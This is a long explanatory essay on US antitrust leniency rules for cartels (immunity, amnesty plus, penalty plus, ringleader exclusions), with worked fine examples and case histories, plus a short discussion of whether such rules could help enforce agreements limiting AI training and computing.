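# Amnesty plus, penalty plus and ringleader exclusions: leniency rules for cartels and their use in AI agreements

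## How leniency for cartel members works, and what an AI agreement would restrict

A cartel is a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. Such an agreement is a crime under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice prosecutes both the companies and the people involved. Since 1993 the Division has offered leniency, under which a cartel member that confesses early enough and then cooperates faces no criminal charge. The Department's 1993 *Corporate Leniency Policy*, which the Division has since rescinded, also called this "amnesty" and "immunity". Immunity is the clearest of the three terms, because "leniency" can also mean a reduced punishment.

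Three further rules adjust this bargain. Under amnesty plus, a firm that came too late for immunity in one cartel gets a smaller fine there if it confesses to a second cartel that investigators had not detected. Under penalty plus, a firm gets a heavier sentence for a second cartel if it failed to find or report it by the time it was sentenced for the first. A ringleader exclusion denies immunity to a member that coerced others into the cartel or, in the current American version, led or originated it. All three rules come from price-fixing enforcement, but they might also be useful in an AI agreement, meaning a treaty or compact in which states or AI developers limit how they build or use advanced AI. Whether they would work there depends first on why they work or fail against cartels.

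### Why cartels are hard to find

A cartel's customers see a higher price but no obvious sign of a crime, because prices also rise together when costs rise or when competitors follow one another's prices without agreeing to. The agreement makes the conduct criminal, and the cartel's members hold nearly all the evidence of it. Daniel Glad said in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech he gave in May 2026 as the Division's head of criminal enforcement, that perhaps only a handful of executives know of a traditional cartel and that they have strong reasons to keep quiet.

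Those reasons include the penalties. A company convicted under the Sherman Act faces a criminal fine of up to $100 million, or up to twice the cartel's gain or the victims' loss if that is more, according to King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), an article by a former Division official now at that law firm. Executives can go to prison. Heavy penalties presumably deter some people from forming cartels, but once a cartel exists, they also give every member more to lose by talking. Immunity removes the penalty for only one member, and the others still face it.

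### The race to confess

A small example shows how leniency changes the members' choices. Firms A and B run a price-fixing cartel, and the fine for a convicted firm is $100 million. If both stay silent, each earns another $20 million from the cartel, but both pay the fine if investigators uncover it anyway. If only one confesses, it goes free and the other pays the full fine. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and going free, so each loses $50 million on average. The table gives the expected result for A and then for B, in millions of dollars.

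| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 if the chance of detection is 10%; −40, −40 if it is 60% | −100, 0 |
| **A confesses** | 0, −100 | −50, −50 |

Suppose the chance of detection is 60%, as it might be once investigators have opened a case. If B confesses, A loses 100 by staying silent but only 50 by confessing too. If B stays silent, A expects to lose 40 by staying silent too and nothing by confessing. A does better by confessing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush to confess to the prosecutor, and each expects to lose 50, although they would have expected to lose only 40 each if both had stayed silent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

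If the chance of detection is 10%, joint silence is instead worth 10 to each firm (20 in further profit minus a 10% chance of losing 100), and confessing while the partner stays silent is worth nothing. A firm that is sure its partner will stay silent therefore stays silent too, and the cartel can go on indefinitely. With these numbers, silence can hold as long as the chance of detection is below 20%.

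It may not hold, though, because a firm is rarely sure of its partner. If A thinks B will confess with probability *q*, silence is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* to A, and confession is worth −50*q*. Silence is the better choice only if *q* is below one in six. So even where investigators have little chance of finding the cartel by themselves, a modest suspicion that B will confess is enough to send A to the prosecutor. Without immunity, a confessor pays 100 like everyone else, so A gains nothing by talking, however little it trusts B. Immunity therefore gives each member reason to worry about its partners as well as the investigators.

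The example's zero for the confessor is somewhat generous, because an applicant for immunity must try to compensate the cartel's victims and may face civil suits from them. King & Spalding note that leniency spares a company treble damages, the threefold compensation private plaintiffs can otherwise win in US antitrust cases, but that civil exposure can still make leniency too costly. If that cost is 15 in the example, a company whose partner stays silent still does better by staying silent too, as long as the chance of detection is below 35%.

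Glad credited leniency with detecting more international cartels than any other single tool the Division has. That is an official's praise for the Division's own program, and a count of detected cartels cannot include those that went undetected in the top left cell of the table. Parker Poe's *Need for Speed* (2026), another law firm's commentary, reported that applications have declined in recent years. This could be because there are fewer cartels, because members see less risk in staying silent, or because confessing has heavier consequences than it used to.

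### Who qualifies for immunity in the United States

The conditions stand in the Department of Justice's *7-3.000*, the chapter on criminal antitrust enforcement in the Justice Manual, which is the department's handbook for its prosecutors. They come in two versions. Type A covers a company that reports before the Division has begun an investigation. It must meet six conditions:

- The Division has heard nothing about the cartel from anyone else.
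- The company reported promptly once it discovered what had happened.
- It confesses candidly and completely, and does so as a company. Separate confessions by a few of its executives do not count.
- It cooperates truthfully and without delay for as long as the investigation lasts.
- It does its best to compensate the victims, repair the harm and improve its own compliance program.
- It did not coerce anyone into taking part, and it "clearly was not the leader or originator" of the cartel.

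If a company meets all six, its current directors, officers and employees also get immunity, provided that they cooperate. This matters because the people who decide whether a company will confess may be the ones who would otherwise go to prison. The department regards prison sentences for individuals as its most effective deterrent against antitrust crime.

Type B is for a company that fails the Type A test, typically because an investigation is already under way or the Division has a tip from someone else. Most of the Type A conditions still apply, including the one about coercers and leaders. The Division may already know about the offense, but it must not yet have evidence against the applicant that would probably sustain a conviction, and it alone judges whether it does. The applicant must be the first to qualify, and its cooperation must advance the investigation. The Division must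 also find that immunity for this company would not be unfair to others, given the nature of the offense, the applicant's role in it, its criminal record and the timing of its application. Employees are no longer protected automatically, but the Division considers protecting them and may refuse.

Type B leniency keeps immunity available after an investigation starts, so firms still have a reason to confess first. The investigation also moves them from the 10% figure in the table to something closer to the 60% figure, so the pressure to confess ought to be greatest at this stage.

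Only one applicant per cartel can receive leniency. The Division enforces this with a "marker", a confirmed place in line. To get one, an applicant's lawyers must report some evidence of a criminal antitrust violation, describe its general nature, name their client, and identify the industry or product precisely enough for the Division to check whether immunity is still available. While one applicant holds the marker, no one else can get one for the same conspiracy. If the applicant then supplies enough information, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter. It normally issues the final letter only after the investigation and any prosecutions of the other members are over, so a successful applicant may have to keep cooperating for a long time.

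Members race to confess because only one can get immunity. If the Division gave immunity to every member that confessed, A and B could each safely wait for the other to confess first, and neither might ever do so.

An individual can also take the single place. Under the Justice Manual, individuals can get leniency on terms close to Type A, and King & Spalding point out that an employee who reports the cartel first may hurt the employer's chances. Type B has no individual counterpart, so someone who comes forward after the Division has learned of the cartel has to rely on prosecutors' case-by-case decisions.

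### The policy as it stands in 2026

Two documents govern the program: the policy text in the Justice Manual, which the Division dates to March 2024, and an FAQ dated January 3, 2023, which explains how the Division applies that text. Both appear on the program's web page, the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy* (2025).

On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice issued its first department-wide disclosure policy for corporate crime. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless certain aggravating circumstances are present. The policy replaces the separate ones that individual divisions and US Attorneys' offices had used, but it does not apply to antitrust. Glad welcomed this exception in May, saying that it leaves the leniency program in place. He added that a company can now settle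 a price-fixing offense through leniency and a related fraud through the new policy. The new policy is open to every company that meets its terms, while antitrust immunity still goes to only one member of each cartel. Law firms writing later in the year describe the same system; PYMNTS's *Race to Report* (2026), published on July 20, presents leniency as a race among conspirators that now has to coexist with rewards for whistleblowers.

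Those rewards are the largest recent change to the race, though they are not part of the leniency policy. The Division launched its Whistleblower Rewards Program in 2025 with the law enforcement agencies of the US Postal Service. An individual whose original information contributes to a criminal fine of at least $1 million can receive a share of it, presumptively at least 15% and at most 30%. On the $100 million fine in the example above, the reward would be between $15 million and $30 million. The program made its first payment, of $1 million, in January 2026, in a case of bid-rigging in online auctions of used vehicles. Several whistleblowers can share a reward in one case, and they can qualify even if the Division already knows of the cartel, as long as their information is new.

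Glad called this a second race, between the insider and the company. In the table, it raises the chance of detection when both firms stay silent, even if A and B trust each other completely, because their trust doesn't bind an engineer or a sales manager. It also gives the company another reason to apply for leniency quickly. According to King & Spalding, employees probably lose their claim to a reward once their company holds a marker, since they then have a duty to cooperate anyway.

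### What an AI agreement would restrict

An AI agreement might limit large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, or require its parties to declare every large computing cluster, a facility where thousands of specialized chips work together. A secret run above the limit or an undeclared cluster would then be a breach, and either would be difficult to manage alone. A lab might need chips from a supplier that keeps the sale off its books, power and buildings from a data-center operator, and money or protection from a government. Two labs, or two states, might pool chips because neither has enough. Or each might discover that the other is cheating and say nothing, because a complaint would invite inspection of its own sites. In all these cases, a few parties share a profitable secret and hold most of the evidence, much as cartel members do. The hidden joint breach is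 the counterpart of the cartel, not the AI agreement itself, even though an open pact among competing labs to hold back would also be an agreement among competitors.

As of early December 2026, the newest plans for such agreements are still proposals. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to secure during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The list contains no cap on training or computing and no penalty for a breach, so leniency would have nothing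 to reduce. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain will seek this international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Also on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how smart superintelligence, AI that surpasses human ability, may become, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick for industry-wide limits, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Outsiders can photograph a data center, but a lab could keep an unreleased model's perplexity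 score secret, so inspectors would probably depend on someone inside to report it.

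## Amnesty plus: the reward for confessing a second cartel

A company that uses amnesty plus gets immunity for the second cartel and a smaller fine for the first. Companies could get that immunity before amnesty plus existed, so the rule adds only the smaller fine.

### From a 1999 speech to the current FAQ

The Division's 1993 leniency policy does not mention amnesty plus. In *"Leniency Plus" and its Potential Minuses*, the antitrust lawyer Tara Reinhart (2019) traces it to a 1999 speech by Gary Spratling, then the Division's deputy assistant attorney general for criminal enforcement. The speech, *Making Companies an Offer They Shouldn't Refuse*, is dated February 16 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Speeches by Gary R. Spratling*). It also set out penalty plus, the heavier sentence for leaving a second cartel unreported.

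*What Next?* (Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti, 2013) describes the rule as a response to concern that companies were fixing prices in several product markets at once. In 1997, two years before the speech, the Division convicted the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche over the citric acid cartel. It also told Roche that it was investigating vitamins and offered lenient treatment in return for help. Roche belonged to nearly every bulk vitamin cartel at the time. According to *Leniency Programs in a Multimarket Setting* (Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg, 2007), its executives denied knowing of any vitamin cartel and tried harder to hide the collusion. Amnesty plus might not have covered Roche, since the Division already suspected the vitamin makers, but the episode shows that a company can settle one cartel case while continuing to take part in other cartels.

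Spratling illustrated the rule with a hypothetical company, XYZ, and the Division reprinted the example in its leniency FAQ in 2008 and 2017. The current FAQ, from January 2023, calls the rule "leniency plus" and covers it in questions 78 and 79. The rule describes how prosecutors will use their discretion. Congress has never written it into a statute, and a court still has to impose the fine.

### What XYZ gets and what it must do

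In the hypothetical, five companies make widgets. One has applied for immunity, and a grand jury is investigating the other four, including XYZ. XYZ investigates internally and finds that its executives fixed widget prices and also took part in a separate sprocket cartel. The Division doesn't know about the sprocket cartel, because the immunity applicant doesn't sell sprockets and no other investigation has uncovered it.

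The U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division's Criminal Enforcement Program* (2005) explains that XYZ can therefore still win immunity for itself and its cooperating staff in the sprockets cartel. XYZ still has to plead guilty in the widgets case, but its plea agreement will recommend a lower fine than its help with that case alone would have earned.

XYZ must meet the usual leniency conditions for sprockets, including being the first to report that cartel. It can call the Division before finishing its internal investigation, and probably should, because another sprocket maker may be about to call. Reinhart advises lawyers to secure a marker early and tell prosecutors that more applications may follow. Prosecutors will say they cannot promise that immunity will still be available for the next product, but they won't reject an application merely because it comes later.

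Cooperation can be burdensome and last for years. By the time XYZ calls about sprockets, prosecutors have usually heard a lot about the company from the widgets applicant, and they may suspect that the same executives colluded wherever they could. They may insist on a wider internal investigation than XYZ had planned, ask for large numbers of documents and question employees about every product they handle.

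Employees are a harder problem. Suppose the same sales director fixed prices in both markets. XYZ needs the director's testimony to win immunity in sprockets. That immunity would protect the director in sprockets but not in widgets, where a prison sentence is likely, so the director's personal lawyer may well block any interview with the company. XYZ can threaten dismissal, but a dismissed director may go to the Division alone and spoil the company's application. Many executives in this position do cooperate, especially those living in the United States, because they expect a better plea deal alongside their employer than alone.

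### What sets the size of the discount

The Division publishes no fixed percentage for the plus. *Measuring the Value of Second-In Cooperation in Corporate Plea Negotiations* (Hammond, 2006) gave the fullest official account of how prosecutors choose one. Hammond, who then held Spratling's old post, named three factors: how strong the company's evidence about the newly reported cartel is; how significant that cartel is, judged by its sales, geographic reach and the number of companies and people in it; and how likely the Division was to find it anyway. The first two factors count for most.

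The chance that investigators would have found the sprockets cartel anyway depends largely on who took part. If the sales director ran both cartels, investigators on the widgets case would have questioned the director, read the director's messages and perhaps discovered the sprockets cartel. If another widget maker also sold sprockets, its witnesses might have revealed it. If the two cartels share few or no companies and executives, the widgets case gives investigators no such leads, so XYZ's report is more useful to them and earns a larger credit. But because this factor carries the least weight, a company with strong evidence of a large cartel can presumably expect a good discount even when the overlap is considerable.

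Hammond defended the lack of a fixed percentage as a way to keep rewards proportionate. A company may report a cartel the Division would never have found, or a minor one with thin evidence, and a flat rate would reward both equally. Without a fixed percentage, however, XYZ has to confess before it knows exactly how much credit it will receive. Outsiders cannot easily work out the credit afterwards either, since prosecutors sometimes tell only the sentencing judge whether a company earned it.

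### The fine in numbers

Suppose XYZ sold $100 million of widgets while the cartel lasted. Federal courts start from the US Sentencing Guidelines, which have been advisory since 2005. The base fine is normally the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offense levels, the company's gain, and the loss it caused. Price-fixing losses are hard to measure, so for cartels the US Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Two* replaces the loss with 20% of the affected commerce. XYZ's base fine is therefore $20 million.

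The next step is to calculate a culpability score, which starts at 5 points for every company under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025). If XYZ has between 200 and 999 employees and a senior executive took part, it gets another 3, for a total of 8. Full cooperation and a clear acceptance of responsibility take off 2, leaving 6. The score determines the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine. In the 2005 edition of the table, reproduced in Justia's *Determining the Fine*, these are 1.2 and 2.4 for a score of 6, and 1.6 and 3.2 for a score of 8. XYZ therefore faces $24 million to $48 million if it cooperates and $32 million to $64 million if it does not. The multiplier in a cartel case cannot fall below 0.75, however low the score, so the bottom of the range for $100 million of commerce is always at least $15 million.

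The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) revised the dollar tables for antitrust offenses and base fines. The revision doesn't change the result of XYZ's calculation, which uses a percentage of sales.

The cooperation discount applies only at this point. Hammond put the average discount at 30% to 35% off the bottom of the range for the second company to come forward, after the immunity applicant. The table uses 30% for ordinary cooperation and 50% for cooperation with the plus. Both percentages are illustrative, and the 50% is a guess at the discount a good report on sprockets might earn.

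| What XYZ does | Range for widgets | Discount off the minimum | Fine for widgets | Position in sprockets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates on widgets and reports sprockets | $24–48 million | 50% | $12 million | Immunity |
| Cooperates on widgets only | $24–48 million | 30% | $16.8 million | Open to prosecution |
| Stays silent about both | $32–64 million | None | $32–64 million | Open to prosecution |

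The plus is worth $4.8 million here, the difference between $16.8 million and $12 million. It matters more if the sprockets cartel is well hidden. Suppose that cartel also affected $100 million of XYZ's sales and would cost the company $24 million if the Division found it. With a 10% chance of detection, immunity in sprockets saves XYZ an expected $2.4 million, and the plus triples the reward for confessing to $7.2 million. With a 60% chance, immunity alone is worth $14.4 million, and the plus adds only a third. The discount is therefore most likely to change a company's decision about the cartels that investigators are least likely to find, which is a good reason to make it larger when the two cartels have few people in common. XYZ will still compare the reward with the profit it expects from continuing the sprockets cartel.

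Coming second in widgets also gives XYZ a lower starting point for its discount, which the table does not show. Prosecutors usually discount the second company's fine from the bottom of the range, but for later companies they may start from the middle or even the top. If XYZ came third and they started from the midpoint, $36 million, the same 30% discount would leave a fine of $25.2 million. Later companies also tend to get smaller percentages. An exceptional report of another cartel could in principle move a late company ahead of an earlier one, but Hammond knew of no case where this had happened. Most companies that had earned the plus by 2006 were already second in line.

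A different credit applies when XYZ gives the Division new information about the widget cartel itself. For example, XYZ might reveal that the cartel began years earlier than prosecutors thought and affected $150 million of its sales, not $100 million. The Division's practice is to leave the extra $50 million out of the calculation, so the base fine stays at $20 million instead of rising to $30 million. At a score of 6, that lowers the bottom of the range by $12 million, more than amnesty plus saves in this example. The Guidelines allow a judge to refuse a company both this credit and a cooperation discount, though no judge had done so when Hammond spoke.

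### Crompton's 59%

Hammond's model case was Crompton, a chemical company that was the second to cooperate in the Division's investigation of a rubber chemicals cartel. Its fine range was $121 million to $242 million. The Division took 59% off the minimum, and Crompton paid $50 million.

The company had earned this by cooperating with the investigation. Within hours of learning of the investigation, it secured many documents, and within days its lawyers admitted its part in the cartel. It conducted surprise searches of two of its own foreign offices and the office of a joint venture. It produced more than 500,000 documents and over thirty witnesses, some of whom gave evidence that implicated its own executives.

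Crompton also searched the rest of its business for collusion and applied for immunity in four more product areas: two synthetic rubbers, heat stabilizers for plastics, and polyester polyols. Together these had annual US sales in the hundreds of millions of dollars. By March 2006, the Division had obtained more than $15 million in fines over one of the rubbers and $33 million over the polyols, while Crompton paid no fines in any of the four areas.

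With a 35% discount, the top of the average range, Crompton would have paid about $79 million, so the extra discount it received at 59% was worth roughly $29 million. Some of that must have been for the speed and quality of its help with rubber chemicals, but Hammond did not separate that part from the plus. The average is also an uncertain baseline, because it may include other companies that earned the plus. Hammond warned that the bar in this case was very high, so 59% is better read as a high-end example than as the typical discount.

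Crompton's executives did less well than the company. Its plea agreement left three senior people without protection, and two of them had pleaded guilty by the time Hammond spoke. Their subordinates received full protection in return for cooperating. The agreement with Bayer, which came third, left out five people.

A company that confesses a second cartel may benefit from that confession again later. When the Division suspects yet another cartel, it sometimes approaches one member in secret and offers immunity for inside help, before the others know that there is an investigation. Hammond said that the Division typically considers only companies that have already proved themselves through immunity, amnesty plus or second-in cooperation.

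### Adoption outside the United States

Several other countries have adopted a version of the rule, and some publish the size of the discount, which the Division leaves open. Brazil's competition law of 2011 cuts the penalty for the first cartel by one third. India's Lesser Penalty Regulations of 2024 allow a further reduction of up to 30% in the penalty for the first cartel and a reduction of up to 100% for the newly reported one. South Korea has tied the discount to the relative size of the two cartels, so reporting a much larger second cartel can cancel the first fine. Canada calls its version "immunity plus" and has generally set the extra reduction at only 5% to 10%. The United Kingdom offers "leniency plus" and decides the amount case by case.

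These differences are large enough to affect whether a company confesses. If the discount were simply taken off XYZ's $16.8 million fine, a further third would save the company $5.6 million, and a further 5% would save it less than $1 million. A published figure also lets a company estimate its reward before it confesses, though only South Korea's scale comes close to the American practice of giving larger discounts for reporting bigger cartels.

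The European Union has not adopted amnesty plus. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, recommended it in 2001, but the European Commission left it out of its 2002 leniency reform. A company that reports a second cartel in Europe can still win immunity for that cartel, but it gets no extra discount in the first case. Some companies report a second cartel anyway. Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg cite the brewer Interbrew, which disclosed a cartel among Luxembourg brewers while the Commission was investigating Interbrew over Belgian beer. Other companies keep quiet. The Japanese company Ajinomoto earned a 50% reduction for its help against the lysine cartel while it belonged to a nucleotides cartel, which another member later exposed.

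Legal scholars had mostly urged the Commission to follow the American example. McElwee, for example, argued in 2004 that volunteers like Interbrew are rare where the law gives them little in return. Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg knew of no economic analysis that explained why the Commission had declined, so they built a model to look for a reason. They found that a company may choose not to confess even its first cartel if doing so would put a second, more profitable one at risk.

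## Penalty plus: the cost of leaving a second cartel unreported

If XYZ settles the widgets case without reporting the sprockets cartel, it gives up the extra discount on its widgets fine. It also risks penalty plus, a heavier sentence for the unreported cartel.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2017) gave penalty plus its own entry in the leniency FAQ for the first time. It is question 80 in the current FAQ. Some defense lawyers feared that the update signaled a change of policy, but the Antitrust Division presented it as a description of existing practice.

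Penalty plus applies only if the Division uncovers the second cartel independently. So a company that discovers its second cartel after the plea can presumably still seek immunity for it, if it reports promptly and nobody else has come forward.

### Missing a cartel and hiding one

How much heavier the sentence gets depends on why the company didn't report. In the 2017 FAQ, the U.S. Department of Justice distinguishes three situations:

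- The company investigated itself but missed the second cartel. If it then pleads guilty and cooperates, its cooperation discount starts from a higher point in the fine range.
- The company made no meaningful effort to investigate, or it knew of the second cartel and chose not to report it. The Division seeks a larger increase and will probably ask the court for probation.
- The company's conduct was among the most egregious. The Division asks the court to treat the silence as an aggravating factor and to set the fine at the top of the range or above it. It may also ask for an outside monitor to make sure that the company develops a proper culture of compliance.

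The rule therefore applies to companies that failed to find a second cartel as well as those that concealed one. A company can search in good faith, find nothing, plead guilty, cooperate fully in both cases and still pay more for the cartel it missed. The search only limits the increase, and a company that never searched is in the same position as one that knew about the cartel and didn't report it.

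The Division's policy was different in 2006, when Hammond said that a company that had failed to find the second cartel should expect its discount to be calculated from the midpoint of the fine range or higher. If the company knew about the cartel and stayed silent, the Division would seek probation and a fine at or above the upper end. For culpable executives who had kept quiet, it would seek jail sentences at or above the upper end of their own range. The 2017 FAQ is milder in its wording, since it reserves the top of the range for "the most egregious cases". It is also vaguer, because it doesn't define those cases and replaces the midpoint with an unspecified "higher point". Hammond had argued in his 2006 speech that companies must be able to predict, with a high degree of certainty, what will happen to them if they don't report.

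### What silence would cost XYZ

Suppose again that the sprockets cartel affected $100 million of XYZ's sales, so XYZ faces a sprockets fine of $24 million to $48 million if it cooperates. The Division gives no figures for its three situations, so the starting points in the table are assumptions. They are Hammond's midpoint for a company that honestly missed the second cartel, and the top of the range for one that never looked for it or kept quiet about it. The fines calculated from both starting points include a 30% discount for cooperation.

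| What XYZ did before its widgets plea | Starting point | Fine for sprockets | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was first to report sprockets | None | None | A further $4.8 million off the widgets fine |
| Searched but missed sprockets | $36 million | $25.2 million | None specified |
| Made no real search, or knew and kept quiet | $48 million | $33.6 million | Probably probation |
| Behaved in one of the most egregious ways | $48 million or more | $48 million or more | Probation, perhaps a monitor |

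Without penalty plus, XYZ would pay $16.8 million for sprockets. If it overlooked that cartel in good faith, penalty plus would add $8.4 million. XYZ would need a 53% discount from the midpoint to bring the fine back to $16.8 million, not far below Crompton's 59%.

If XYZ goes on fixing sprocket prices after its widgets conviction, the Sentencing Guidelines can add up to 2 points to its culpability score for the earlier offense. That would raise the fine range to between $32 million and $64 million before penalty plus applies.

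Whether these amounts persuade XYZ to report the second cartel depends on how likely it thinks the Division is to find it. In this example, keeping quiet doubles the fine if the cartel is found, from $16.8 million to $33.6 million. That increase adds only $1.7 million to XYZ's expected costs if the chance of detection is 10%, and about $10 million if it is 60%. The amnesty plus discount is worth $4.8 million regardless of the chance of detection, because XYZ collects it as soon as it reports. The threat of a higher fine is therefore weakest for the best-hidden cartels, so the Division has to rely mostly on the discount to get them reported.

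### From Roche to Hitachi

Hoffmann-La Roche, which denied the vitamin cartels during the citric acid case, is the standard example of a company that hid a second cartel. In 1999 it paid $500 million over vitamins. *The Antitrust Division's Amnesty Program*, by Geibelson and Taggart, compares this with the $105 million that the grain processor ADM paid in 1996, a record at the time. The Roche case cannot show that penalty plus works, because Spratling announced the rule only in 1999, after Roche had lied. The size of the fine also doesn't show how much the lie added to it, since Roche would have owed an enormous sum for so many cartels anyway.

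The case of the German chemical company Hoechst better shows how far prosecutors will go. Hoechst had already faced charges over sorbates, a group of food preservatives, when the Division pursued it over monochloroacetic acid, a chemical used in plastic additives, drugs and herbicides. AZoM (2003) reported that Hoechst agreed to plead guilty and pay $12 million for conspiring on that product from 1995 to 1997. The fine was reportedly about 130% above the guideline minimum, which would put the minimum at roughly $5.2 million. The top of a cartel fine range is usually twice the bottom, so Hoechst would have paid about 15% more than the top. On XYZ's range, the same multiple of the minimum gives a fine of $55.2 million. Hoechst was also the third company to plead guilty in that cartel, after Akzo Nobel and Elf Atochem. Pleading late normally moves a company up within the range, but it wouldn't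 by itself explain a fine above it.

The case of Bridgestone, the Japanese tire maker, is the largest of these after Roche's. In 2011 the company agreed to pay $28 million for rigging bids and bribing foreign officials in Latin America, in a case about marine hose and other industrial products, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bridgestone Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty to Participating in Conspiracies*. It did not disclose that it had also spent years fixing the prices of anti-vibration rubber parts sold to Toyota, Nissan and other carmakers. In 2014 it agreed to pay $425 million for the price fixing, about fifteen times the first fine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bridgestone Corp. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Price Fixing on Automobile Parts* calls the failure to disclose in 2011 "a factor" in the amount but does not state how much it added.

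The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2014) with Bridgestone allows a rough estimate of how much non-disclosure added to the company's fine. It puts the affected sales at about $750 million and records that the company had at least 5,000 employees and that senior people took part. By the method used for XYZ, the base fine would be $150 million and the culpability score 8 after credit for cooperation, giving a fine range of $240 million to $480 million. The actual fine was $425 million, well above the midpoint of $360 million. A company with the same sales that came second and got 30% off the minimum would have paid $168 million. Some of the $257 million difference must reflect when Bridgestone came forward and how much its help was worth, but non-disclosure probably accounts for a good part of it.

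The plea agreement also suggests a limit on penalty plus. Because the fine exceeded $100 million, prosecutors had to maintain that they could prove a gain or loss of at least $212.5 million, half the fine, and Bridgestone agreed not to contest this for the purposes of the plea. Prosecutors would find it harder to obtain a very large increase from a company willing to contest that figure.

It is unclear whether Bridgestone missed the rubber parts cartel or hid it. Automotive World (2014) reported that the company said it learned of the investigation in May 2012, seven months after its first plea. Its managers had known of the cartel much earlier. The Division accused Bridgestone of failing to disclose the cartel, which fits either account. The other terms resemble those for a company that made no real search or kept quiet. Prosecutors would recommend three years' probation with a yearly report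 on antitrust compliance, and would ask for a monitor only if Bridgestone failed to deliver those reports.

Hitachi Automotive Systems' case is closer to an honest failure to find a second cartel. In 2013 Hitachi paid $195 million over starters, alternators and other electrical car parts, and it received credit for substantially helping the investigation. While giving that help, it failed to discover that it had also fixed the price of shock absorbers from the mid-1990s until 2011. In 2016 Hitachi Automotive agreed to pay at least $55.48 million for this second cartel. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hitachi Automotive Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty* says the company "failed to clean house", but does not allege that it knew about the cartel and kept quiet. The Division still planned to recommend three years' probation and a fine substantially above the bottom of the range, which it described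 as its usual approach when a company fails to uncover everything before a plea. Under the FAQ that followed a few months later, probation is likely when a company makes no meaningful search or conceals what it knows. Either prosecutors considered Hitachi's search inadequate, or a company that honestly fails to find a second cartel can be treated more harshly than the FAQ suggests.

The treatment of KYB, another shock absorber maker, shows what a cooperating company can otherwise expect. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the Division recommended a fine of $62 million, 40% below the bottom of a range of $104 million to $207 million. KYB paid more than Hitachi, even though the Division went below the minimum for KYB and above it for Hitachi.

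### Whether it pays a company to look

The Division justifies penalty plus as a reason for companies to investigate themselves thoroughly. The figures in the table can be used to check this. Suppose XYZ does not know whether it has a second cartel. Its lawyers put the chance at 20% and expect a search to find the cartel half the time if there is one. If the Division has a 60% chance of finding it unaided, the search is worth about $3 million to XYZ, compared with $1.5 million without penalty plus. If the Division's chance is only 10%, the search is worth about $900,000, compared with $650,000. These sums leave out the cartel's profits and any civil claims, both of which make XYZ less eager to find anything.

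The rule rewards a company for searching for a second cartel, but the reward is small if the cartel is well hidden, and a worldwide investigation by outside lawyers could easily cost more than $900,000.

Abolishing the extra penalty for an honest miss would lead more companies to begin a search but give them less reason to search well. With a 60% chance of detection, it would raise the value of a search from $3 million to $3.5 million, because a company that had searched and found nothing would no longer pay more than the ordinary fine. But it would reduce the additional value to XYZ of a better search, one that finds the cartel three times out of four, from $1 million to about $740,000. The penalty also has a practical justification, because prosecutors may find it hard to tell a careful search that failed from a show of searching, and the 2017 FAQ contains no test for a "meaningful effort".

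Defense lawyers object that a company does not fully control what its search finds. Reinhart points out that some employees don't mention their dealings with competitors unless asked specifically, and that others admit only what already shows in phone logs and business records. The company then faces a heavier penalty for what they held back. It also cannot tell when it has searched enough, because trouble in another product may surface only when other companies answer their subpoenas. Reinhart also warns that a company that missed a cartel will lose its amnesty plus benefits on the products it did report. The 2017 FAQ lists no such forfeiture, but if prosecutors do impose it, the risk is much larger than the table suggests. For example, a company that reported a cartel in sprockets but missed a third cartel in gaskets could lose the benefits it had gained by reporting the sprockets cartel.

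The Justice Department responds that a company with one cartel has good reason to suspect others. About half of the Division's international cartel investigations in 2006 had begun with evidence from a different market, and Hammond thought that an executive who readily meets competitors to divide up customers has probably done it before. The Division also lets companies search in stages, and it will widen an applicant's marker if the conspiracy is bigger than first reported. This answers part of the complaint about cost, but it does little to help a company whose sales director lied to its lawyers.

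A company might still prefer not to know about a cartel, because of how the Division decides when the company discovered it. Under the 2017 FAQ, discovery generally occurs when the board or the company's lawyers first hear of the conduct, even if top executives had taken part in it for years. Since 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice has also required applicants for immunity to report promptly after discovery. A board that finds a cartel and then hesitates can therefore lose its chance of immunity, while one that never investigates can still apply years later if no one else has applied first. Penalty plus counters this incentive by treating a company that failed to look for a second cartel the same way as one that knew about it and hid it, but the rule applies only to companies that have already pleaded guilty once.

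## Why linking two confessions can expose cartels or protect them

Once prosecutors have a case against XYZ over the widget cartel, amnesty plus and penalty plus both push it to confess to the sprocket cartel. But XYZ's lawyers can anticipate this. If exposing one cartel is likely to bring down the other, the company may keep quiet about a cartel it would otherwise have confessed to. It may even consider the later bargain when choosing which cartels to join. Economists have modeled these earlier decisions and found that linking two confessions can either expose cartels or protect them.

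### After the first cartel comes to light

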